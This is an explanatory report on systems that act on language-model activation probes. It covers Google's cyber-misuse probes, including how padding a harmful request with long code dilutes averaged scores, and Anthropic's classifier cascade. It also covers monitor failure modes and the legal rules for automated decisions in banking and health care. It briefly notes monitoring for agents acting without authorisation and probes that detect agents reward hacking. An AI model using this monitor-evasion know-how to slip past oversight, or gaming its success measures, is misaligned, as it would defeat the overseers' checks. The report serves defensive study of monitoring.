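The probe flags hazards whether or not the model's reply handles them well. If the model mishandles 27 percent of hazards, as the refined list suggests, about 15 of the 151 flagged drafts are bad and 136 are good. The p in the condition should then be 10 percent, the failure rate among flagged drafts.

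If the nurse repairs nine in ten bad drafts and spoils one in a hundred good ones, her break-even point is 0.01/0.91, or about 1 percent, so review passes easily. Steering had a break-even point of about 20 percent. If it spoiled good drafts on benign messages as often as it broke correct detections, it would do more harm than good here, even though it passed when the researchers counted only hazards. The table shows what each action would do to the 151 drafts under these assumptions.

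| | Review after sending | Blocking until review | Automatic correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts repaired | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Good drafts spoiled | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Delay | None for the reply; up to ten minutes for a correction | All 151 patients wait for the nurse | None |
| Staff time | 7.5 hours | 7.5 hours, with patients waiting | None, unless someone checks samples |
| Can the clinic undo a mistake? | Yes, unless the patient has already acted on the reply | It can release the reply, but not recover the lost time | Only if someone notices |

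Review and blocking take the same staff time, so the choice between them depends on whether ten minutes with a bad reply would do more harm than a ten-minute delay. For a patient with a numb hand, ten minutes of false reassurance could be dangerous, but so could ten minutes with no reply. When the system blocks a reply, it should therefore immediately send her fixed advice on when to call an ambulance.

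Blocking makes more sense when the output itself does the harm and nobody can take it back, as when an agent is about to reveal a password. A block can stop the output before it leaves the system, while a reviewer ten minutes later would be too late. Blocking also stops some harmless work, but that loss may be slight if the user can rephrase the request or appeal to a person.

Correction has an advantage when there is no time for review and a block would leave the user with nothing. To justify using it, the clinic would have to test it on past messages, including benign ones, that played no part in choosing the steering direction. It would also have to sample steered and unsteered drafts the same way, and compare the results with steering in a random direction. With 15 bad drafts among 151 and a recovery rate of 24 percent, steering fixes more drafts than it spoils only if it spoils fewer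 than about 2.7 percent of the good ones. To show this with 95 percent confidence, the clinic would need to steer about 110 good drafts without spoiling any.

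## Systems that already act on model internals

AI companies have begun to use readings of model activations in widely used products. In the systems they have described, a reading usually triggers a second check or a refusal. Automatic correction, which the clinic would find hardest to justify, is much rarer. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published the most detail, both about probes meant to detect requests for help with an attack.

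### How Google's probes score a very long input

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and check the user's input but not the model's reply. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, so a user can surround a harmful request with thousands of pages of harmless code. Each probe scores every token, and its developers must choose how to combine those scores into one.

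Averaging a probe's token scores works for short inputs. Suppose the ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. With 40 other tokens, the average is (50 − 40)/50, or 0.2, and a threshold of 0 catches the request. In an input of a million tokens, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it. Using the highest token score instead avoids this dilution, but a longer input then has more chances to produce a high score by accident and set off a false alarm.

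An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. This doesn't solve the problem either, because a million small weights can outweigh ten large ones. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected therefore limits each average to ten consecutive tokens:

window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is its learned weight, and both sums run over the ten tokens. The score for the whole input is the highest window score, so harmless code far from a harmful passage can't lower the score.

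The table compares the designs on long inputs that the researchers made by adding requests to large amounts of code. The researchers trained the first four probes only on short inputs.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
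| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long inputs also worked but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The attention probe in the second row missed only 10 percent of short attacks, so testing on short inputs would not have revealed the problem.

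### Passing, blocking or asking a language model

The researchers then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. If the probe scores an input at τ₁ or below, the input passes. If the score is τ₂ or above, the input counts as an attack, and a product can block it. Anything in between goes to the language model, which reads the text and classifies it. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.9, for example, the language model would classify an input that scores 0.5.

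The cascade had a lower error score than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. In one setting, it sent 8 percent of inputs to Flash. The margins of error overlapped at most settings, so the evidence that the cascade costs less is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate. Beyond a certain point, sending more inputs to Flash made the results worse, which suggests that the probe was more accurate than Flash on inputs with extreme scores.

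Kramár and colleagues chose an error score that gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless security question 2. These weights suit a product with few attackers among its users, but people who work in computer security get most of the false alarms. On its own, the selected probe flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary short requests and 6.7 percent of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Flash flagged 14.1 percent of those security questions.

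All these figures come from tests on prepared data, so the 0.7 percent is not Gemini's false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues say only that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. They don't say which probe design Google chose, whether a language model checks the uncertain cases, or what happens to a user whose request the probe flags.

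### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It checks replies as well as requests, and it runs while the model is writing.

1. A linear probe scores each new token from the model's activations.
2. The software keeps a running average of these scores, so that one odd token is less likely to set off an alarm.
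3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the user's messages and the reply so far.
4. The software combines the two scores and stops the reply if the result is too high.

The combined score is

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.65 − 1.80 = −0.15. With a threshold of 0, the reply would continue, so a negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score.

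In December 2025 the researchers ran the system on a month of real traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared about 109 of every 110, so the system refused 0.05 percent of all traffic. That figure includes correct refusals, so the share wrongly refused was at most 0.05 percent. The researchers call this a shadow deployment, which usually means that a system scores live traffic without affecting users, so these exchanges were probably not actually refused.

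Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, reports that the system adds about 1 percent to the cost of computation, compared with 23.7 percent for the version from 2025. It also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. The paper's own comparison shows a smaller improvement:

| System | Cost of monitoring (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
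|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, as rebuilt for the comparison | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

By these figures, refusals fell by about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even less. The probe's clearest benefit is that it reduces the added computation to an eighth of that cascade's. Anthropic had seen the potential for such savings in 2025, when a classifier that added one layer's worth of computation slightly outperformed a separate classifier that added about 25 percent.

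Determined adversaries remain a problem for all of these systems.

### Why the probe comes first

When McKenzie and colleagues held false alarms to 1 percent, the best language model they tested caught only 55 percent of high-stakes messages, 12 percentage points more than their best probe. The probe caught far more when they allowed false alarms on 20 to 40 percent of harmless messages. No product could refuse that many requests, but a language model could recheck them without the user noticing, so they recommend a probe as the first stage. Gao's later test on the same messages, in which the alarm missed its detection target, also supports using a probe to select messages for a language model to check.

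Their cascade sends the language model the cases closest to the probe's median score, then averages the probe's and the language model's scores. It often matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a half to a third of the compute. Even a language model that did worse than the probe improved the results, so the two must have made different mistakes. The experiment ranked a complete set of messages before choosing which to send to the language model. A live product has to handle each message as it arrives, so its operator would need to use past traffic to set the range of scores that count as uncertain.

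The designs differ in what the probe can decide alone. In the cascade that Google tested, the probe can pass an input or label it an attack without a further check. In Anthropic's system, the probe can let an exchange continue but can't refuse one until the classifier has checked it. Both systems therefore rely entirely on the probe when its score is low, as it was for about 94.5 percent of traffic in Anthropic's trial. An operator can find out what the probe misses by also sending a random sample of low-scoring exchanges to the second stage.

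### When the monitor itself fails

Any monitor will sometimes crash or return a result too late, and the operator has to decide in advance what happens then. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents free software for running probes on live models, with a setting for each of the main options.

The model has to wait for an inline probe before writing the next token, so the probe can stop a reply early but also slows it down. An asynchronous probe processes queued activations separately. It doesn't slow the reply, but the user may have read the reply before the probe returns a result. In the clinic, an inline probe could withhold a draft, while an asynchronous one could only alert the nurse.

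The operator can give an inline probe a time limit, such as a quarter of a second. If the probe exceeds the limit or crashes, the software can fail open, which lets the reply continue unchecked, or fail closed, which stops it. Khatri considers failing open appropriate for quality monitors and failing closed appropriate where an unchecked reply would be worse than a truncated one.

If the software blocks replies whenever the monitor fails (failing closed), those failures can cause more refusals than the working monitor does. A probe that times out on one exchange in a thousand would block 1,000 replies per million, twice as many as Anthropic's classifiers refused. Letting replies through instead (failing open) does little harm when failures are rare and random, but a fault that lasts all night leaves every message unchecked. Neither setting is safe for a patient with a numb hand, so the clinic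 would do better to send her its fixed advice on when to call an ambulance and put her message at the top of the nurse's list.

After five consecutive failures, Undercurrent by default stops enforcing the time limit, records a warning, and waits as long as the probe takes. This avoids a timeout at every token, but a probe that has stopped responding could hold up replies indefinitely. An operator who has chosen to fail closed should therefore test what happens after the fifth failure.

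An asynchronous probe can fall behind until its queue fills up. The software then discards the oldest activations, discards the newest, or slows the model down. Khatri tested all three with a deliberately slow probe. Discarding lost about half of 1,008 activations, while slowing the model down kept them all but cut its speed from 21.3 to 9.9 tokens per second. A monitor that raises no alarm may have examined only half of the reply, so the operator needs a count of the skipped activations, which Undercurrent provides.

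These tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop and don't show how much delay inline probes would add to a large model on specialised processors. The first version can intervene only by stopping a reply. Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

### Alarms that end with a person

Some systems use the model's computation to select what people should review. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused it. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence reason. The assessment takes little extra compute because the model has already processed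 the conversation, but it is text that the model writes rather than a reading of its activations.

On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can itself be wrong. A 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce 100,000 false alarms in ten million harmless conversations, too many for people to read, so the priority score largely determines which conversations reviewers see.

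OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its internal traffic for AI agents that act without authorisation. Activation probes form the first layer, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond at the end. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect agents gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task, which could serve a similar purpose.

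### Banks and hospitals

There appear to be no comparable public accounts of a bank or hospital using activation readings to make automatic decisions about customers or patients. The clinical studies of probes and steering used prepared cases or examination questions, so they did not affect any patient's care.

Lack of access is a likely obstacle, because a probe needs the model's activations and a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually receives only text. The hospital would have to run an open model itself or depend on the supplier's monitors. Those monitors are designed to detect help with weapons or cyberattacks, so they may not flag a reply that misidentifies a stroke as a side effect.

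Probes built for a broader purpose make mistakes that would matter in a bank or hospital. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a harmless question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, then classified it as low-stakes once they removed the word "emergency". The probe also failed on prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering". A bank or hospital would need to test for such errors on its own messages. The probes improved markedly after training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used.

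### What a mistake does to the person affected

The table lists what each documented system does and what remedy exists. Anthropic's cyber safeguards are separate from its weapons classifiers, and the company doesn't say whether the cyber safeguards read activations.

| System | Automatic action | Can someone undo it? | Who can appeal? | Where people decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's cyber probes | Not described | Not described | Not described | Experts labelled training examples |
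| Anthropic's weapons classifiers | Stop the reply | The user can ask again in other words | No route described | Setting rules and thresholds |
| Anthropic's cyber safeguards | Block the request | The user can ask again in other words | Security professionals, for some categories | Setting the categories |
| Claude's self-assessment | Ranks a conversation for review | A reviewer can dismiss the alarm | No route described | Reviewing the conversation |
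| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Sends activity to further checks | A later check can dismiss the alarm | No route described | The final response |

The cyber safeguards have the clearest remedy. Anthropic blocks some activities that are almost always malicious, such as developing ransomware, and users can't apply to have those blocks adjusted. It also blocks activities with legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, but verified professionals can apply for fewer interruptions. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded this programme to three levels of access. It is open only to customers with paid plans or billing, so a student on the free plan can't use it. The results for Google's probes suggest that the people who most need such a route are those who most often ask innocent questions that look dangerous.

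Users can appeal against an action only if they know about it. According to PulseAugur's *Anthropic embeds invisible safeguards in Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic has confirmed that it alters prompts and uses steering to prevent people from using the model's output to train other models. The article, a brief item from a news aggregator, is weak evidence and doesn't specify what triggers the steering. If a company did steer a model because a probe raised an alarm, and didn't tell the user, the user might get a worse answer without learning why.

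Refusing one request is a small automatic act because it affects only that request. The user learns of it at once, can rephrase, and keeps the rest of the service. A refusal can still matter, since a security engineer fighting off an intrusion may need the answer immediately. But closing her account would deny her every future request because of a single past one, and perhaps cut her off from her work.

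Errors that are tolerable for refusals quickly become intolerable for accounts. Suppose someone makes ten harmless requests a day, and the system wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of them. The chance of at least one wrong refusal in a year is

1 − 0.9995³⁶⁵⁰ = 0.84

She would get about two refusals a year and might hardly notice them. If the company closed accounts at the first refusal, she would have an 84 percent chance of losing her account. In practice the errors would cluster among people who work with dangerous chemicals or pathogens, so fewer accounts would close than if the errors were spread evenly, but those people would lose theirs sooner.

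Closing an account also requires more than a probe's score for a passage of text, because a judgment about a person depends on what she has done over weeks and what else the company knows about her. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company's Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted malicious operations between December 2025 and August 2026, and how the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. These decisions about groups such as suspected state-backed hackers and commercial spyware vendors are based on investigations rather than one score.

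Reporting someone to the authorities is harder still to undo. The company can correct its report, but it can't reverse a search or an arrest that has already happened. Suppose 10 users in a million are planning a serious crime, and an alarm catches nine of them but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 innocent people. If the software refuses one request from each flagged user, the innocent ones lose a few minutes. If it automatically reports every flagged user, the police receive more than 1,000 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to someone planning a serious crime.

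## What the law requires of the human and of the explanation

When a bank or clinic acts on a probe's score, its legal duties in the European Union depend largely on whether a person or software makes the decision. In the United States, one legal test for medical software is whether a professional can check its recommendations, and lenders must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or software decides.

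Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications, and a probe on the model's activations gives one applicant a score of 0.88 for likely default. A loan officer could read the application and weigh the score, or software could refuse everyone who scores above 0.8. Similarly, a nurse could consider the clinic's score of 0.88 for an emergency, or software could use that score alone to decide what happens to the message.

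### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with her, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply if a bank officer really makes the decision, but it still applies if the officer only reconsiders automated refusals on request. In that case, the officer's review is a safeguard.

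The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. The agency gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

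The Court held that a credit agency's score could itself be the automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have made a decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

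Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment as applying even when bank staff took part, because they nearly always followed the score. That seems right, although the Court set no percentage threshold and did not examine what the staff did. The case also involved two companies, and a bank that runs its own probe could argue that it can explain the score itself, so there is no gap in protection. But the Court's broad definition of a decision does not depend on how many companies are involved, so the bank would be unwise to rely on that difference.

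The rules are stricter for the clinic because it handles health data. An automated decision that uses such data needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 has no exception for protecting someone's life, although that is a lawful reason for processing personal data in general. A European clinic would probably need consent or a specific law if its software alone decided which messages wait until evening, since the wait could seriously harm a patient.

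Article 22 still applies in its original form in December 2026, but it may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later article, *The Digital Omnibus*, reports that an early draft by the member states dropped this change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed on their position on the wider package on 21 October. They must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

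### What the applicant can ask the bank to explain

When Article 22 applies, the person affected is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, summarises the Dun & Bradstreet judgment on what this requires. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and that the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

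Publishing the weights of the bank's probe would explain nothing to the applicant, because the weights apply to activations and not to facts about her. The bank could truthfully tell her that the model read her whole application, but that would not help her much either.

The Court suggested a more useful explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. The bank can find this out by rerunning the model with one fact changed. If the applicant's score falls from 0.88 to 0.76 when her monthly income is changed from €2,000 to €2,400, the bank can tell her that the higher income would have brought her below the threshold.

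Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, argues that explanations added to complex models are only approximations, and so are too unreliable to use for overturning unfair decisions. He would limit fully automated decisions to models that people can interpret directly. His objection is strong against attribution methods, which can give different answers for the same prediction, but weaker against the income test, because the new score is the system's actual output for the changed application. But the test covers only the changes the bank tries. If the probe responds partly to the applicant's age, which the model may have inferred from her writing, raising her income in the test will not reveal that. The result may also depend on how the application words the income, so the bank should try several wordings.

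### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or triage emergency patients. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it.

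Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment and emergency triage. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it is postponed until 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

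Some systems may never have to comply. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended text, under which the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private bank could therefore introduce its probe in 2027, leave the design unchanged, and stay outside Article 14 indefinitely. Fine-tuning the underlying model often makes a probe unreliable, so the bank may need to retrain the probe. If retraining counts as a significant change, which is unclear, the bank would have a reason to keep using an outdated probe.

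Article 86 gives people affected by decisions based on most Annex III systems a right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, also covers decisions in which a person took part. If the loan officer weighs the score and refuses the loan, the applicant could ask the bank what part the score played.

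The July amendment did not postpone Article 86, so the article formally applies from 2 August 2026, but hardly anyone can use it yet. Any system in service today was on the market before December 2027, and on a literal reading the Act will apply to its operator only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Articles 14 and 86 therefore give the applicant little or no protection in December 2026, and her main protection against an automated refusal is the GDPR.

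### The FDA's test of independent review

The FDA, the American regulator of medicines and medical devices, does not apply a general ban on automated decisions. It has to determine whether software is a medical device, in which case the maker may need clearance or approval before selling it. A 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory tests or sensors.
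2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a patient's records.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency intends to apply the statute but is not binding. The FDA issued it on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month. Software would not fail the statute's first criterion just by reading a model's activations, because that criterion concerns signals from equipment that measures the body.

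The clinic's alarm fails even if a nurse reviews every message. The FDA reasons that a professional who must act urgently is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, increases under time pressure. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a professional. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the revised guidance moved the limit on urgent uses from the third criterion to the fourth but kept the same overall approach. The FDA still has not defined "time-critical".

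The result can change when the decision is less urgent. If the other criteria are met, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from ordinary clinical information. It would enforce them if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. A probe that helped a nurse plan routine follow-up might therefore not be regulated as a device, but one that looked for strokes would be.

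Even without time pressure, a bare score of 0.88 would not be enough. The FDA gives the example of software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The software is a device because the professional cannot tell which information it used, whether the training cases resemble her patients, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. A developer could display highlighted phrases or feature labels beside the score, but the guidance does not specify how to establish that these are the variables the model used.

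If the software sends its drafted advice to the patient without going through the nurse, it fails the third criterion more directly, because that criterion covers only recommendations to professionals. The FDA may still choose not to enforce its requirements for some low-risk software, but it is unlikely to do so for software that advises someone who might be having a stroke.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

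In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to explain a refusal of credit. A lender that refuses an application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days, and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient.

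This duty is the same whether an officer or software refuses the loan. If the officer refuses mainly because the probe gave 0.88, "high risk score" is not an adequate reason, and the bank has to find out what in the application produced the score.

Because the law requires explanations to be accurate, their faithfulness is a legal matter. If one attribution method points to the applicant's short employment history and another to her existing debts, the bank can't simply choose the one that sounds better. It should change each fact in the application, measure the effect on the score, and report the facts that affect it most. It also has to check for factors that the law forbids lenders to use, such as sex or race. The dashboard experiment with chatbots showed that a language model can infer a user's gender from a conversation, so a probe could respond to an applicant's sex even if the form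 doesn't include it.

### Where human review changes the result

The table applies the rules to the score of 0.88 in both versions. For the AI Act, it assumes a system that the Act will cover once the postponed duties apply.

| Rule | A person weighs the score | The score decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Outside the prohibition if she really decides; probably inside it if she nearly always follows the score | Prohibited without an exception; stricter conditions for health data |
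| GDPR, information about the logic | Required if the score counts as the decision | Required |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The design must allow effective oversight | Same |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The applicant can ask for an explanation | Same |
| FDA, stroke alarm | Device | Device |
| FDA, routine follow-up | Possibly not a device, if the nurse can review the basis | Device |
| Regulation B, refusal of credit | Specific and accurate reasons | Same |

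Human review changes the result only under the GDPR and, for routine follow-up, under the FDA's test. In both cases, the review must be more than nominal. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) defines human intervention as input from someone with the competence and authority to change an algorithm's output. An officer with both may still approve whatever the software proposes.

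Careful officers will often agree with an accurate score, so their rate of agreement does not settle whether they are really deciding. The bank could test this by having them judge a random sample of high-scoring applications without seeing the score. Suppose they refuse 60 percent of that sample, but 98 percent of similar applications when they do see the score. The score is then changing more than a third of the outcomes, which is good evidence that they draw strongly on it. If they refuse 95 percent without the score, the applications themselves explain most of the agreement. The bank would then have a better defence, but not a certain one, because the Court in SCHUFA relied on how regularly refusals followed low scores.

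Review can also fail because it covers the wrong cases. The clinic's nurse promptly opens only the messages above the threshold, so the decision to leave the rest until evening is automated, however carefully the nurse handles the others.

A human's involvement can reassure people whether or not it protects them. Yurrita and colleagues asked 223 people to consider a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Participants rated decision-makers as more able and more benevolent when a person worked with the software than when the software decided alone. The experiment measured only perceptions and did not test whether the human reviewers corrected mistakes.

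### What the rules assume about explanations

Explanations serve two purposes under these rules. Under the GDPR and Regulation B, the explanation goes to the person affected, who can use it to correct her data or challenge the decision. Both require the explanation to be faithful, meaning that it must be true of how the lender decided. Under the FDA's fourth criterion and Article 14 of the AI Act, the professional or overseer needs enough information to judge the output for herself. Both rest on the assumption that someone with relevant information, training and time will notice when the software is wrong.

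None of these rules expressly requires evidence that an explanation helps a reviewer catch errors. The FDA comes close in saying that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to see whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Such a test could show that nurses find and understand the explanation without showing that they reject more wrong recommendations. The FDA also recommends describing how the algorithm performed in clinical studies, but an algorithm's accuracy does not measure how well people catch its errors.

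Article 14 could become stricter in practice because it requires effective oversight. A regulator could reasonably ask for proof that overseers catch errors, and the technical standards still in preparation could specify how to measure this. On automation bias, the text requires only that overseers can remain aware of it, and under a lenient reading an on-screen warning might satisfy that. The trials with clinicians and lay people give little reason to expect that awareness or an explanation will be enough for overseers to catch errors.

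The FDA's test also creates an awkward incentive. Software that meets all four criteria avoids device regulation, so adding an explanation to meet the fourth can reduce the evidence the developer has to produce. Suppose nurses reviewing routine follow-up advice catch 40 of 100 planted errors without the explanation and 41 with it. The explanation might still help the software qualify for the exclusion. A clinic buying such software should therefore ask for the results of a trial like this one, even though the law does not require the developer to run it.

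## When acting without a human check would be justified

If nurses miss most planted errors, with or without an explanation, a clinic may reasonably ask what their check adds. Researchers disagree about what would justify removing it. Some want models that people can read, some consider thorough testing enough, and others think someone must be able to give reasons for each decision.

### Models that people can read

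Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that such decisions call for interpretable models, whose form is simple enough for people to follow. She rejects the usual alternative of adding a second model to explain a complex one. If the explanation reproduced everything the complex model computes, it could replace that model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong the other 10 percent, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

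Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It requires more than 130 entries. If staff mistype 1 percent of them, the chance of at least one mistake in a form is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 0.73

Rudin reports that a three-rule model using only age and past crimes predicts as well as COMPAS. A judge could check the model by hand and would see at once that it doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but many judges may not know that.

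She also calls it a myth that accuracy requires complexity. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Readable models revealed mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

This evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age and income, and much weaker for free text like a patient's message. A linear probe doesn't meet her standard because, although its formula is short, its inputs are thousands of activations that mean nothing to a nurse. The clinic should first try having patients fill in a symptom form and applying a short rule to their answers. If the rule catches as many emergencies as the probe, the clinic has little reason to automate with something nobody can read.

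### Testing instead of explanation

The philosopher Alex John London holds that accuracy should come before explanation in much of medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument: doctors often don't know what causes a disease or why a treatment works, and if they chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have unnecessary tests.

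*On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) describes a similar view from Ghassemi and colleagues, who would have clinicians rely on rigorous testing across diverse populations rather than explanations of single outputs. Medicine already treats drugs this way. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Ghassemi and colleagues also warn that clinicians who see a heatmap tend to assume the model responded to whatever they themselves consider important in the highlighted area.

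The argument from testing is persuasive, but it depends on what the test measured. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described models that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. Accuracy on past records therefore doesn't validate a new action. The case also partly supports Rudin, since the researchers spotted the problem in a simpler model whose rules they could read.

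Buijsman gives further examples of people making poor use of accurate advice. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time. They scored 53.9 percent with the advice and 55.5 percent without it, largely because they kept their own answer in 72 percent of disagreements. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an AI that was 85 percent accurate did worse and put in less effort than those with one that was 75 percent accurate.

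Buijsman takes such results as a reason to want explanations, though he concedes that the common kinds of explanation have brought little improvement. The results are at least as good a reason to doubt a human check that nobody has measured. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system produces better outcomes overall, an argument based on outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

### Reasons that guide and reasons that justify

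Better results may not satisfy the person affected by a decision, who may want to know what to change or whether the decision was fair. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, argue that the leading explanation methods help with neither. They imagine a law school that admits students by feeding their test scores and grades to a neural network. An explanation algorithm fits a straight line to the network's boundary between acceptance and rejection. On that line, an applicant with a test score of 175 would need a grade average of about 3.0. The network actually requires 3.4, so she would plan her next application around the wrong number.

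They compare such an algorithm to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge refused a prisoner parole. The clerk notices that everyone released that morning had earned a high-school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that he was refused for lacking one. That pattern fits the morning's decisions but may have nothing to do with the judge's reason.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a decision needs acceptable reasons, which don't have to be the ones that produced it. A bank refusing credit could cite any legitimate ground that fits the case, such as a low credit score. Babic and Cohen reply that allowing this would conceal discrimination. A judge might cite a lack of remorse when sentencing Black defendants severely, but never apply that standard to white defendants. The pattern of sentences would be unjust even though each one had an acceptable reason.

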